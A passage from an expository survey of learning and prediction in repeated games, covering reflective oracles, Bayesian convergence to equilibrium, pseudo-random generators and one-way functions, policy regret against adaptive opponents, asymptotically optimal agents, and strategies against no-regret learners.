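If the predictor's rule for forming beliefs is fixed, each history of play leads to one belief, and with that belief the predictor is indifferent for at most one size of bonus. There are only countably many histories, so a bonus drawn from a continuous range has probability zero of making the predictor indifferent after any of them. The predictor therefore almost certainly never has a reason to randomise. The same holds for the evader.

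But if both play deterministically, they can't both predict well. If each foresaw the other's move in the same round, the predictor would match the evader's bit and the evader would choose the opposite of the guess, which is impossible. So at least one side must keep making mistakes. In an earlier abstract, Foster and Young describe the mistake as giving a real chance to one action when the opponent is certain to take another.

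These mistakes don't fade with experience. Foster and Young conclude that the predicted probability of some action is far from the true one for a positive fraction of the time, because each attempt to predict behaviour changes it. In some games, this happens whatever learning rule the players use. The result covers rational players who learn only from observed actions.

### Reflective oracles

Two programs that try to run each other never finish, as in the dispute over Scriven's argument. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proposed a way to avoid this in *Reflective Oracles* (2015). In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions of a specified kind in a single step. A *reflective oracle* answers questions about programs that may call the same oracle.

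A question consists of a program T, an input x and a number p. It asks whether T outputs 1 on x with probability greater than p. Leike and colleagues define the oracle by two rules:

- If T outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle answers 1.
- If T outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p, the oracle answers 0.

In all other cases the oracle may give either answer or choose at random.

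Consider a program that queries the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with probability greater than one half, and then outputs the opposite of the answer. The oracle can't always answer 1, because the program would then always output 0, and it can't always answer 0, because the program would then always output 1. But if the oracle answers 1 half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half. Neither rule applies in that case, so this random answer is allowed, and no other answer is. If the threshold is 0.8 instead of one half, the oracle must answer 1 with probability 0.2, which makes the program output 1 with probability 0.8. The price of a sentence about its own price settled at its threshold in much the same way.

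The rules also cover programs that may run forever. If a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise never halts, the oracle must answer 1 for p below 0.3 and 0 for p above 0.5. The rules don't constrain its answers between those values. Wyeth and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which the answers switch from 1 to 0 at a single point between 0.3 and 0.5. If that point is 0.4, the oracle treats the program as if it output 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 with probability 0.6. The missing probability, which caused problems for Solomonoff induction, is divided between the two bits.

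### Matching pennies with an oracle

The predictor's program can query whether the evader's program outputs 1 with probability greater than one half, and guess 1 if the answer is 1. The evader's program can make the same query about the predictor's program and output the opposite of the answer. Each program is then a best response to the other, and neither has to run the other.

Suppose that the evader emitted 1 with probability above one half. The oracle would report this to the predictor, which would always guess 1. The oracle would then report to the evader that the predictor's probability of guessing 1 is above one half, and the evader would always emit 0, contradicting the assumption. A probability below one half fails in the same way. The evader must therefore emit 1 exactly half the time, which requires the oracle to answer the evader's question at random. The oracle's rules allow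 this only if the predictor's probability of guessing 1 is also exactly one half, so both programs must play the equilibrium.

Holmes and Moriarty can use the same method. Moriarty goes to Dover if the oracle answers that Holmes will go there with probability greater than 0.4. Holmes gets off at Canterbury if it answers that Moriarty will go to Dover with probability greater than 0.6. The oracle's answers are consistent only if Holmes goes to Dover with probability 0.4 and Moriarty goes there with probability 0.6, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's solution.

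All of this depends on private randomness. *Reflective Oracles* assumes that separate calls are statistically independent, even for the same question. An evader that repeats the predictor's question therefore gets a fresh random answer, which contains no information about the predictor's actual guess. If the oracle gave every caller the same random answer, the evader could look up each guess and contradict it.

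### A class that contains its own best replies

Leike and colleagues use the oracle to build a large class of strategies that satisfies the grain of truth condition. The class contains every strategy that a program can carry out with coin flips and calls to one fixed reflective oracle, including all computable strategies. To be useful, it must also contain a mixture of all its members, to serve as a prior, and the best replies to that mixture.

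As with Solomonoff induction, the mixture is difficult to compute because each prediction is a ratio of two probabilities that a program may only be able to approach from below. Wyeth and colleagues write a program that approaches the numerator from below and uses the oracle to find the denominator, which is the probability that the program itself gave to the moves so far. It finds the denominator by querying the oracle on whether the probability is above one half, then above a quarter or three quarters, and so on. The oracle can answer without the program being run, so the program can refer to itself without an endless loop. The resulting strategy gives every sequence of moves at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any other member gives it.

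For the best reply, a player can use the oracle to estimate the value of each action as accurately as she likes. But estimates can't establish that two values are exactly equal, and in matching pennies the equilibrium depends on exact equality. The solution is to write a program that outputs 1 with probability

1/2 + (value of action A − value of action B)/2

and to ask the oracle whether this is greater than one half. The player takes A if the answer is 1 and B if it is 0. If one action is better, the oracle must name it. If they are equally good, the oracle may choose at random, and the player loses nothing.

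So a best reply to beliefs about the class is also in the class, even when the opponents are equally powerful Bayesian players of the same kind. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), contains the proofs for games with several players.

Nachbar's theorem doesn't apply because the class lacks some deterministic strategies. Every decision problem has a deterministic best reply, but a program with access to the oracle often can't carry it out, because the oracle breaks ties at random. To show that the third condition fails, Wyeth and colleagues describe a strategy that contradicts program 1 in round 1, program 2 in round 2, and so on. Every deterministic strategy in the class is one of these programs, so in at least one round it takes an action that the contradicting strategy never takes.

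They reply to Foster and Young that the class is countable, so it can't cover payoffs that vary by arbitrary real numbers. Within the class, the oracle can assign missing probability so that two actions have exactly equal values. The two theorems are therefore compatible. Only countably many numbers are computable, with or without the oracle, so a payoff drawn from a continuous range is almost certainly not computable. If real payoffs vary in that way, the positive theorem almost certainly doesn't cover the players' game. A defender can answer that no agent can represent such a payoff exactly.

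### What the players learn

If the players know each other's strategies, the oracle leads to equilibrium. Leike and colleagues prove that, in any computable game, the class contains strategies for all players that are best replies to one another, even after histories that never occur.

Players who don't know each other's strategies have to learn. Wyeth and colleagues prove that Bayesian players with the mixture as their prior satisfy Kalai and Lehrer's conditions in any computable repeated game. For any ε above zero, play therefore eventually comes close, with probability 1, to that of an equilibrium in which no player could gain more than ε by changing strategy. In matching pennies, players who care mainly about the current round end up choosing each bit about half the time. The 2016 paper suggested this result without proving it. It also claimed that every player must know the others are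 Bayesian, which Wyeth and colleagues show is unnecessary.

Two Bayesian players can each have a grain of truth and still never reach equilibrium if they don't know what game they are playing. In an example from Leike and colleagues, the players don't know that the game is matching pennies, or even that there is another player. The predictor keeps guessing 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, … and the evader always emits 0, so the predictor wins two thirds of the rounds. Either could win every round by changing strategy, but neither ever experiments, because each has a prior that gives a very high probability to receiving nothing forever after any departure from its routine.

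A method called Thompson sampling avoids this. The player draws one hypothesis at random according to its current probability, instead of averaging over all of them. She acts as if it were true for long enough to cover most of the future that matters to her, then draws again. If each round counts 10% less than the one before, for instance, 44 rounds cover 99% of the total weight. Eventually she draws hypotheses that make her try something new, so a pessimistic prior can't permanently keep her from exploring.

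If all players in any computable game use this method, then for every ε above zero, the probability that each player's strategy is within ε of a best reply tends to 1. The game need not be repeated, and the players need not know at the start that the others exist. But they don't learn what would happen after moves that nobody makes, so the equilibrium they reach is weaker than the one fully informed players can reach.

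### How far anyone could compute it

No program can compute a reflective oracle. If one could, a second program could compute the oracle's answer about the second program's own behavior, instead of querying the oracle, and then do the opposite. The oracle could not avoid this contradiction by answering at random, because the second program would be deterministic.

A program can, however, approach a reflective oracle in the limit. Leike and colleagues describe a search that lists all questions and considers the first k of them, with each answer's probability rounded to a multiple of 2⁻ᵏ. It runs the programs in those questions for k steps to check whether the answers break the rules. If they pass, it moves on to k + 1 questions with finer rounding, and if no extension passes, it goes back and tries other answers. Since each stage has only finitely many options, every answer eventually settles.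 But no one can tell when an answer has settled, and ten questions already have about 10³⁰ possible sets of answers to search.

Leike and colleagues take this as a sign that practical methods could follow from the theory. But neither their theorem nor the later one shows how quickly play approaches equilibrium or how well players do if they stop the search early.

A greater difficulty is that all players must use the same oracle. Suppose two drivers in a coordination game each keep left if, according to the oracle, the other will keep left with probability greater than one half. One consistent oracle leads both drivers to go left, and another leads both to go right. If the drivers used different oracles, one could go left and the other right, each fully expecting the other to choose the same side. Assuming a shared oracle therefore assumes some of the coordination that Kalai and Lehrer's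 critics had objected to. Wyeth and colleagues call the assumption critical and say that it is hard to see how to justify it. They suggest that it may be more reasonable for members of a common culture, or for parts of a single mind.

### Agents that predict themselves

A single agent has a better reason to use one oracle throughout, since it can use the same one to predict itself and its surroundings. Wyeth and colleagues apply their construction to Self-AIXI, a variant of Hutter's AIXI. AIXI is an ideal agent that uses a Solomonoff-style prior over environments and plans all its future actions. Self-AIXI instead predicts its own later actions as it would predict anything else, and picks the current action that looks best given those predictions.

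Earlier work suggested that Self-AIXI eventually performs as well as AIXI, but assumed that the agent's own strategy belongs to the class of strategies it predicts over, and gave no example of such a class. The class of strategies that use a reflective oracle is one example. The convergence argument also requires a technical condition on what the agent would do in situations it never reaches, and no one has shown that any such class meets this condition.

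*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Meulemans and colleagues, bases a theory of multiple agents on self-prediction. Each agent is uncertain about its own future actions and learns about them from experience, as it does about everything else. In Kalai and Lehrer's theory, a player assumes that her own choice is no evidence about her opponent's next move. An agent that predicts itself may instead notice that the others run similar algorithms, which makes its own actions evidence about what they will do.

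Suppose an agent playing the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs above is sure that the other agent will make the same choice. It expects 0.7 from cooperating and 0.3 from defecting, so it cooperates, although defecting would give it a higher payoff against any fixed move by the other. Meulemans and colleagues argue that such reasoning leads to new kinds of equilibrium, and to forms of cooperation that agents can't reach if they treat themselves as separate from their environment. Neither side can gain from cooperating in matching pennies, because one wins exactly when the other loses.

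They also extend the theory to agents that start from a Solomonoff prior, and show that these agents can form consistent predictions of one another, however many levels deep. They suggest that these idealised agents could serve as a gold standard for learning among several agents. Solomonoff defended his own predictor as a gold standard, and Sterkenburg's reply applies here too, because the agents' predictions of one another may no longer agree in a computable approximation.

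### Knowing the odds without knowing the move

In matching pennies, two players who satisfy these theorems come to expect each bit with probability close to one half. Those expectations are correct but don't help either player win. Each is still right only about half the time, so both fail the standard of eventually always being right.

Learning does help against weaker opponents. Against an evader that always emits 0, a Bayesian player who uses the mixture and cares only about the current round soon wins nearly every round, because that evader is in the class and the mixture learns to predict it. The same is true of any computable evader that doesn't randomise. An equally capable opponent leaves no such pattern to find. Even if Moriarty knows that Holmes gets off at Canterbury with probability 0.6, he will still miss him 52% of the time.

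## Whether a bounded agent can be unpredictable

Holmes can hold Moriarty to those odds only if Moriarty can't work out which station Holmes will randomly choose. The regret bounds and the reflective oracle's solution to matching pennies depend on the same condition. But an ordinary program can't make a random choice by itself. Without a physical source of noise, it uses a pseudo-random generator, which computes a long string of random-looking bits from a short string called the seed.

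Hibbard argues that a pseudo-random generator is not enough to make an agent unpredictable, because an opponent with enough computing power can simulate it. In his software experiments, two players competed for space in their lookup tables, and over a wide range of settings one of them ended up with all of it. When Hibbard made random choices frequent enough, neither player could keep all the space. Those choices were pseudo-random, and the tables were too simple to predict them, but he expects that more sophisticated players could. Whether the regret guarantees hold without true randomness therefore depends on how much computing power an opponent needs to simulate the generator.

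### Generators and the next-bit test

A generator can run for a very long time without repeating and still be easy to predict. Suppose the seed is three bits, and each later bit is 1 if the bits two and three places before it differ, and 0 if they are the same. The seed 110 gives 1100101, which then repeats. With a 128-bit seed, a similar rule can run for about 10³⁸ bits before it repeats, and its output contains almost as many 0s as 1s. But an opponent that knows the rule can easily compute every later bit from the first 128.

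Manuel Blum and Silvio Micali proposed a stricter standard in the early 1980s. Budinich and Fortnow (2011), in *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness*, give the definition. A generator turns a short random seed into n bits, in time polynomial in n. Its output is *next-bit unpredictable* if, for every efficient opponent and every c > 0, the chance of guessing a bit correctly from the bits before it is at most

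1/2 + 1/nᶜ

once n is large enough. "Efficient" means that the opponent's running time, or the size of its circuit, is also polynomial in n. Andrew Yao proved that a generator passes this test exactly when no efficient program can tell its output from true coin flips with a noticeable advantage. A pseudo-random generator, in the strict sense, is one that passes.

Nobody has proved that such generators exist. Håstad, Impagliazzo, Levin and Luby showed that they exist if and only if *one-way functions* do. A one-way function f is easy to compute but hard to invert. Given f(x) for a random x, no efficient program has a noticeable chance of finding an input that produces f(x). Multiplying two large primes is a standard candidate, because nobody has published an efficient way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from their product. If one-way functions exist, for any δ > 0 some generator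 stretches a seed of nᵟ bits to n bits. With δ = 1/2, for example, it would stretch 1,000 bits to a million.

Budinich and Fortnow describe a generator for the case where f also maps strings of a given length one-to-one onto strings of the same length. The seed has two halves, x and y. The generator computes f(x), f(f(x)) and so on, up to n applications of f. For each result, it counts the positions where both the result and y have a 1, and records 0 if the count is even and 1 if it is odd. It outputs these bits in reverse order, so each new bit depends on a value one step further back. An opponent that could predict the next bit noticeably better than chance could be turned into a program that inverts f.

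### Why an efficient opponent gains almost nothing

Suppose a predictor uses the generator's output as its guesses, and an efficient evader wins 51% of the rounds on average. In at least one round, say round 700, the evader must win with probability at least 0.51. To test whether a string of bits came from the generator or from coin flips, we use the string as the predictor's guesses, run the evader against it, and check who wins round 700. If the string came from coin flips, the evader wins with probability exactly one half. If it came from the generator, the probability is at least 0.51. This efficient test would tell the generator's output from coin flips, which contradicts the generator's definition once n is large.

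The same proof works for smaller advantages. Budinich and Fortnow conclude that if one-way functions exist, then for every k, no efficient opponent gains more than 1/nᵏ per round on average once n is large enough. An evader that reacts to earlier guesses does no better, because the test reproduces its reactions.

The argument also extends to exponential weights with pseudo-random bits in place of coin flips. If the learner, the rules in its class and the evader are all efficient, we can simulate the game efficiently and measure the regret. An evader that pushed the expected regret noticeably above the usual bound would again let us distinguish the generator's output from truly random bits. So a learner with a random, secret seed doesn't need a fresh coin flip for each guess.

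### What an unlimited opponent can do

An opponent with unlimited time can try every seed. A 128-bit seed has 2¹²⁸ possible values, and each observed bit rules out about half of those that remain. After 128 bits, we expect about one wrong seed to be left. After 168 bits, the chance that any wrong seed still fits is about one in a trillion, so the opponent can predict the rest of the game.

Budinich and Fortnow's opponent can start winning before it has identified the agent's seed. It lists every seed that fits the moves so far and bets on the move that most of them produce. Each loss eliminates at least half of the list, so it loses at most 128 rounds if the seed has 128 bits.

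They prove a better bound on the average by counting what the opponent gains in each round, both in wins and in information about the seed. If 75% of the remaining seeds agree on the next move, the opponent wins with probability 0.75, so its expected wins minus losses is 0.5. It also learns an average of 0.81 bits about the seed from seeing the move. If the seeds are evenly split, it breaks even on average but learns one full bit, and if they all agree, it is certain to win but learns nothing. The expected wins minus losses and the expected number of bits learned always add up to at least 1. Since the seed contains only 128 bits, the opponent's wins over 10,000 rounds exceed its losses by at least 9,872 on average, so on average it loses at most 64 rounds.

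This supports Hibbard's claim, but the search is enormous. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ seeds, and a machine that tested 10¹⁸ per second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all. Lengthening the seed by one bit doubles the search while adding little to the predictor's work. A 400-bit seed has more than 10¹²⁰ possible values, so by Lloyd's estimate, which Hibbard relied on, no opponent in this universe could search them all. His theorem about simulating every opponent remains true, but it requires an evader with enough time for such a search.

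This assumes that the opponent has no better method than trying seeds one by one. The bad generator above also had 2¹²⁸ seeds, yet an opponent could predict it without any search.

### How many coin flips a repeated game needs

Budinich and Fortnow also work out how much randomness players with unlimited computation need. In n rounds of matching pennies, the only equilibrium requires each player to flip a coin n times. If each has only (1 − γ)n flips, the best they can reach is an approximate equilibrium, in which neither could gain more than γ per round by changing strategy.

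For example, a predictor with 9,000 coin flips for 10,000 rounds could use one flip in each of the first 9,000 rounds and follow a fixed pattern afterwards. An evader that knew the pattern would win about 4,500 of the first 9,000 rounds and all of the last 1,000, or about 5,500 in total. By the theorem, the predictor can't do better by spreading its coin flips differently.

If later rounds count for less, a fixed number of coin flips is enough even for an endless game. For example, if each round counts 10% less than the one before, a player can flip coins for 44 rounds and then follow a pattern, because the remaining rounds carry only about 1% of the total weight.

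In *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?*, Hubáček, Naor and Ullman (2015) extend the result to every two-player zero-sum game. Playing n rounds requires n times as much randomness as playing one. A choice made with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6 contains about 0.97 bits of randomness, so Holmes and Moriarty would each need about 971 bits to repeat their chase 1,000 times.

Players with some common interest need far less randomness. Hubáček and colleagues add two actions, "cooperate" and "punish", to matching pennies. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3, a player who exploits a cooperator gets 6, and a player facing punishment gets at most −3. In their equilibrium, both players cooperate in every round except the last, when each flips a coin. A player who exploits the other gains 3 at once, but then loses at least 3 because the other punishes for the rest of the game. Each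 player therefore needs only one coin flip, however long the game is.

How much randomness efficient players need in matching pennies depends on whether one-way functions exist. Budinich and Fortnow prove that if one-way functions exist, both players can use generators with seeds of only nᵟ bits, and neither can gain noticeably by switching to another efficient strategy. They also argue the converse, that equilibria with so little randomness exist only if one-way functions do. Their proof of the converse assumes that the opponent has a fixed advantage in every round, but a generator that fails the next-bit test may be only slightly predictable, and only in some rounds.

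Hubáček and colleagues give a more careful proof of the converse, which covers all two-player zero-sum games where no fixed action is always at least as good as the others. If one-way functions don't exist, an efficient opponent can gain a noticeable advantage over any efficient player whose number of random bits grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The advantage in the proof is small because the opponent plays randomly until it can reliably forecast the other player's next move, and then uses that forecast in a single round. In a million rounds of matching pennies, this strategy guarantees less than one extra win. They leave open whether an efficient opponent could gain a fixed amount per round.

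In another case, the side with more computing time has the advantage, as Hibbard would expect. Budinich and Fortnow show that if the opponent's running time is at most nᵏ for some fixed k, a player can manage with a seed whose length is proportional to log n, but needs more running time than the opponent. For a million rounds, such a seed might have 60 bits, with about 10¹⁸ possible values. An opponent with time to try them all would win almost every round. This result also needs a stronger assumption, that some problem solvable in exponential time requires exponentially large circuits.

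### Learning a process with a hidden state

The forecast in Hubáček and colleagues' proof comes from a more general result in Naor and Rothblum's *Learning to Impersonate* (2006). In their example, Bob proves his identity to Alice by sending messages based on a secret they share. Eve knows the program that Bob runs, but not the secret. She watches his messages and tries to estimate the probabilities of the next one so that she can impersonate him. Bob may flip new coins, remember earlier messages and change his behaviour over time. Naor and Rothblum call such a process an *adaptively changing distribution*. A predictor with a secret seed is a special case, in which the evader plays Eve's role.

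If Eve has unlimited computing power, she can always succeed. She keeps track of how likely each possible secret is, given the messages so far. If nearly all the likely secrets imply almost the same probabilities for the next message, she can use any of them to make a forecast. Otherwise, the next message will on average reveal at least a certain amount of information about the secret. This can happen only a limited number of times, because the secret contains a limited amount of information. For a 128-bit secret, if Eve wants her probabilities to be within 0.1 of the true ones and accepts a 10% risk of failure, the proof gives a bound of about 82 million observations. That is far more than the 128 bits that could identify a generator's seed, because the theorem also covers processes whose outputs are mostly random and reveal very little about the secret.

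A forecast for a round fixed in advance can fail, because Bob could send the same message in every earlier round and start using the secret only in that one. Naor and Rothblum's Eve therefore waits for a round in which the likely secrets lead to similar forecasts.

Naor and Rothblum then prove that an efficient Eve can learn every efficient process of this kind if and only if one-way functions don't exist. (Here, a one-way function need only be hard to invert for infinitely many input lengths, not necessarily all.) The existence of one-way functions therefore lets a predictor use a short seed to stay unpredictable, and also prevents an efficient evader from learning every process with a short secret.

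Even without one-way functions, Eve can predict no more than someone who knew the initial secret. If Bob flips a fresh coin for each message, even that person would give each side a probability of one half. A predictor that flips a fresh coin for each round of matching pennies is therefore still safe.

*Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2023) shows that in a world without one-way functions, the predictor could not protect itself by hiding its program as well as its seed. A single efficient learner could handle every efficient process without knowing which one it was facing. The learner uses a version of Solomonoff induction with a time limit on each program. Running this induction directly would normally take far too long, but an efficient way to invert functions would also provide an efficient way to approximate its predictions. With the accuracy and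 risk in the example above, and ignoring constant factors, the learner needs about a thousandth as many observations as Naor and Rothblum's efficient one. It also succeeds with high probability when it picks the round for its forecast at random beforehand, whereas Naor and Rothblum had thought that a learner must use its knowledge of the process to choose the round as it goes along.

### What would settle the disagreement

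A learner that flips fresh coins needs a source of randomness that the opponent can't see or predict, but no assumption about computation. People are a poor source of such randomness. A learner that stretches a short seed needs the seed to be random and secret, one-way functions to exist, and the opponent to be limited to efficient computation. Hibbard's conclusion holds against a seeded learner if the opponent has enough computing power to search the seeds or has a faster way to find the right one.

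A proof that P = NP would show that there is a faster way for an opponent to find a seed that fits the observed bits. NP is the class of problems whose solutions we can check efficiently, and P = NP would mean that we could also find those solutions efficiently. Finding a seed is one of these problems, because we can check a seed by running the generator and comparing its output with the observed bits.

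Proving that short seeds can protect a learner from every efficient opponent requires proving that one-way functions exist. A proof that P ≠ NP would not be enough, because some problems in NP might be hard, even on average, even if nobody could efficiently produce hard problems together with their solutions, which is what a one-way function does. Russell Impagliazzo called this possible world "Pessiland", and Hirahara and Nanashima note that no one has ruled it out.

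Even that proof wouldn't show that a particular generator is safe with a 128-bit seed, because the definitions limit an opponent's success only once n is large enough. The evidence that a particular generator is safe is that people have tried to predict its output and failed, and someone could find a better method at any time.

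## What counts as success when the opponent reacts

A learner can use private randomness to hide its next guess, but the opponent still sees its earlier guesses and can respond to them. Regret does not account for these responses, because it compares the learner and the fixed rule on the same sequence.

In matching pennies, comparing the learner with a fixed rule on the same bits makes the rule look better than it is. Suppose an evader always emits the bit that the learner is less likely to guess, and the learner makes about 5,000 errors in 10,000 rounds. "Always 0" might also make about 5,000 errors on those bits. But if the learner had always guessed 0, the evader would have emitted a 1 every time, and the learner would have made 10,000 errors. In other games, the same comparison can hide a large loss.

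### When the first action decides everything

*Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) gives an example in which only the first action matters. A learner chooses between actions A and B in each of 10,000 rounds, and the loss in the first round is 0 for either action. If the learner starts with A, both actions have a loss of 1 in every later round, but if it starts with B, both have a loss of 0.

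A learner that flips a coin for its first action loses about 5,000 on average. Its regret is zero, because the other action would have produced the same loss in each round. But a learner that always chose B would have lost nothing. Ordinary regret relies on an impossible situation, in which the opponent reacts to the learner's actual choices while the learner makes different ones.

Arora and colleagues therefore define *policy regret*, which takes the opponent's reactions into account. Let ℓₜ(a₁…aₜ) be the loss in round t after the actions a₁…aₜ. The two kinds of regret relative to a fixed action b are

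ordinary regret = Σₜ [ℓₜ(a₁…aₜ) − ℓₜ(a₁…aₜ₋₁b)],

policy regret = Σₜ [ℓₜ(a₁…aₜ) − ℓₜ(bb…b)].

If the opponent is oblivious, policy regret is the same as standard regret. If the opponent is adaptive and has unlimited memory, no learner can guarantee low policy regret. With two actions to choose from, every learner starts with one of them at least half the time. The opponent can assign a loss of 1 in every round if the learner starts with that action, and no loss otherwise. The expected policy regret is then at least half the number of rounds.

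A learner can reduce its ordinary regret by making the alternatives worse. Suppose that whenever the learner takes a certain action, the opponent gives every action a loss of 1 in the next round. A learner that repeats this action forever has almost no regret, because after the first round every other action would have had the same loss.

Low ordinary regret and low policy regret can also require opposite behaviour. An example is the Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent that plays tit-for-tat, with the earlier payoffs (0.7 each for mutual cooperation, 0.3 each for mutual defection, 0.9 for exploiting a cooperator) and 0.1 for the exploited player. Whatever the opponent does in a given round, defecting gives the learner 0.2 more than cooperating, so every cooperation adds 0.2 to its ordinary regret. A learner with low ordinary regret must therefore defect nearly always, and it averages about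 0.3 per round, while a learner that always cooperates gets 0.7. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) raises the question of whether low policy regret implies low ordinary regret, and this example shows that it does not against tit-for-tat.

### Opponents that forget

Tit-for-tat responds only to the learner's last move. Arora and colleagues call an opponent *m-memory-bounded* if each loss depends only on the current action and the m actions before it. Against such an opponent, a learner can keep its policy regret low by switching actions less often. It divides the game into batches, repeats one action throughout each batch, and treats the average loss as the result of a single round.

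With batches of 100 rounds, a learner facing tit-for-tat averages a reward of about 0.7 per round in a batch of cooperation and 0.3 in a batch of defection. Only the first round of each batch depends on what the learner did before that batch. The learner can now see that cooperation gives a higher reward.

In general, if the original method has regret of at most R(J) over J rounds, the version with batches of length τ > m has policy regret of at most

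τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

The first term is the original regret, scaled up because each decision now covers τ rounds. The second covers the m rounds at the start of each batch when the opponent may still be reacting to the previous batch, and the last covers an incomplete final batch. Arora and colleagues apply this bound to EXP3, a form of exponential weights for learners that see only the loss of the action they took. With two actions, a million rounds, batches of 100 and an opponent that remembers one move, the bound is about 41,000, or 4% of the rounds. With the best batch length, policy regret grows as T^(2/3), compared with √T for ordinary regret.

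Recent papers limit the opponent in other ways. In *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026), the opponent's strategy in each episode is a fixed function of the learner's last m strategies, so it stops changing once the learner has repeated a strategy m times. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) lets the opponent remember everything but limits the total effect of its reactions to order √T. This limit excludes the opponent that reacts to the first action for the rest of the game. It can also exclude an opponent that adds a loss each time the learner switches actions, although that opponent remembers only one round.

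### Exploring forever or stopping too soon

An agent in an unknown environment faces a similar difficulty, because its actions affect which rewards it can get later. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) consider agents that try to do well in every deterministic computable environment. In each round, they compare the discounted future reward the agent will get with the most any agent could get from that point on. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if this gap tends to zero in every environment, and *weakly asymptotically optimal* if the gap's average over time tends to zero in every environment. A weakly optimal agent may keep making serious mistakes forever if they become rare enough.

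No computable deterministic agent is even weakly optimal. For any such agent, the diagonal construction gives a computable environment that runs the agent's program and gives a reward of 1 for any action except the one the program chooses.

No deterministic agent, even one that no program could carry out, can be strongly optimal if the discount function is computable. Suppose each round counts 10% less than the one before, so the next three rounds carry 27% of the total weight. In one environment, the action "up" always gives a reward of 0.5 and "down" always gives 0. Each time the agent begins a run of three downs, the value of its future is at most about 0.36, instead of 0.5. A strongly optimal agent can do this only finitely often, so after some round r it never chooses down three times in a row.

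A second environment is identical up to round r. After that, three downs in a row unlock a reward of 1 for every further down. The agent never discovers this and gets at most 0.5 per round, although always choosing down would be worth about 0.73 even if the first three downs gave no reward. If it had kept testing for such a reward, it would have failed in the first environment.

Weak optimality allows the agent to keep testing. For the case where future rewards are discounted by a fixed percentage per round, Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that has a list of possible environments and usually acts as if it were in the first one that fits its experience. In round n, it has a 1/n chance of starting a burst of about log n random actions. Over a million rounds, it starts about 14 bursts on average, none longer than about 14 rounds. The bursts eventually become long enough to cover nearly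 all of the future that matters to the agent, and one of them eventually consists of the right actions. No program can carry out this method, because no program can always find the first environment that fits.

Bursts this short are not enough for an agent that becomes more patient as it gets older. With a discount weight of 1/(k(k+1)) in round k, an agent in round n gives half of the remaining weight to the next n rounds. A valuable reward can therefore lie behind a run of downs that lasts as long as the agent's whole past. If the agent keeps trying such runs, it spends too much of its life on them, but if it stops, it may miss the reward. Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic agent is even weakly optimal for this discount function.

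Later results show how much optimality depends on the assumptions. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) obtains optimality for finite classes of environments, among others. If the two environments above were the only possibilities, the agent could try three downs once after round r and learn which one it was in. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) proves strong optimality with probability 1 for an agent that explores at random and looks only a bounded distance ahead. Its chance of exploring tends to zero, but there is no fixed round after which exploration is certain to have stopped.

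Asymptotic optimality also ignores irreversible mistakes. Lattimore and Hutter point out that an agent counts as optimal once it enters a "hell" it can't escape, because no other agent could do better from there. In Arora and colleagues' example, a learner that starts with A is optimal in this sense from the second round on, but every later loss adds to its policy regret. Neither standard gives the learner a way to avoid the mistake, because the learner had no evidence about A before choosing it. Arora and colleagues compare their limit on the opponent's memory to Ryabko and Hutter's 2008 condition that an agent can recover quickly from its mistakes.

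### Selling to a learner

An opponent with its own goals can profit from knowing how a learner learns. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) studies a seller who offers one item per round to a buyer with low regret. The buyer's algorithm is *mean-based*, meaning it rarely chooses an action whose total payoff so far is well below another's. Exponential weights and EXP3 are both mean-based.

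In their example, the item is worth 1/4 to the buyer in half the rounds, 1/2 in a quarter of them, and 1 in the remaining quarter. The buyer sees the value before each decision and learns separately for each value. With any fixed price, the seller earns at most 1/4 per round on average, or 3,000 over 12,000 rounds.

The seller can do better by giving the item away for the first 6,000 rounds and charging 1 for the rest. When the value is 1/2, the buyer gains 1/2 from each free item and then loses 1/2 each time it pays. Its total from buying at that value stays positive until the end, so it keeps buying. When the value is 1/4, it gains 1/4 from each free item and then loses 3/4 each time it pays, so it stops after round 8,000. The seller earns 4,000 in total, with 2,000 from rounds 6,001 to 8,000, when the buyer always buys, and 2,000 from the last 4,000 rounds, when it buys half the time.

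The buyer still has low regret. At a value of 1/2 it ends up with nothing, which is what it would have had if it had never bought. The seller can collect nearly all of the 6,000 that the items are worth to the buyer by offering more options. Even if the buyer refuses to bid more than the item is worth, the seller can earn 3,500 by lowering the minimum bid during the game.

When its value is 1/2, the buyer would have done better to act as it did at a value of 1/4 and stop after round 8,000. Braverman and colleagues construct an algorithm that also has low regret relative to what the buyer does at lower values. Against a buyer using this algorithm, the seller can't do noticeably better than charging the best fixed price.

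### The payoff from committing first

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) extends the analysis to other two-player games. Its benchmark is the *Stackelberg value*, the most a player can get by publicly committing to a choice of probabilities and letting the other player make a best reply. Committing first is never worse than playing a Nash equilibrium and is often better.

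The opponent can get almost the Stackelberg value per round against any low-regret learner by choosing its moves with the same probabilities in every round, adjusted slightly so that the learner has only one best reply. The game must meet a mild condition, but the opponent doesn't need to know the learner's algorithm. An opponent that knows the learner is mean-based can sometimes get much more, as in this version of their example. Each cell gives the opponent's payoff first.

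| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Middle | Learner plays Right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opponent plays Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Opponent plays Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 0. The opponent gains only when it plays Bottom and the learner plays Right. But if the opponent commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner does better with Middle than Right. If the opponent commits to Bottom half the time or less, it averages at most 0 against Right.

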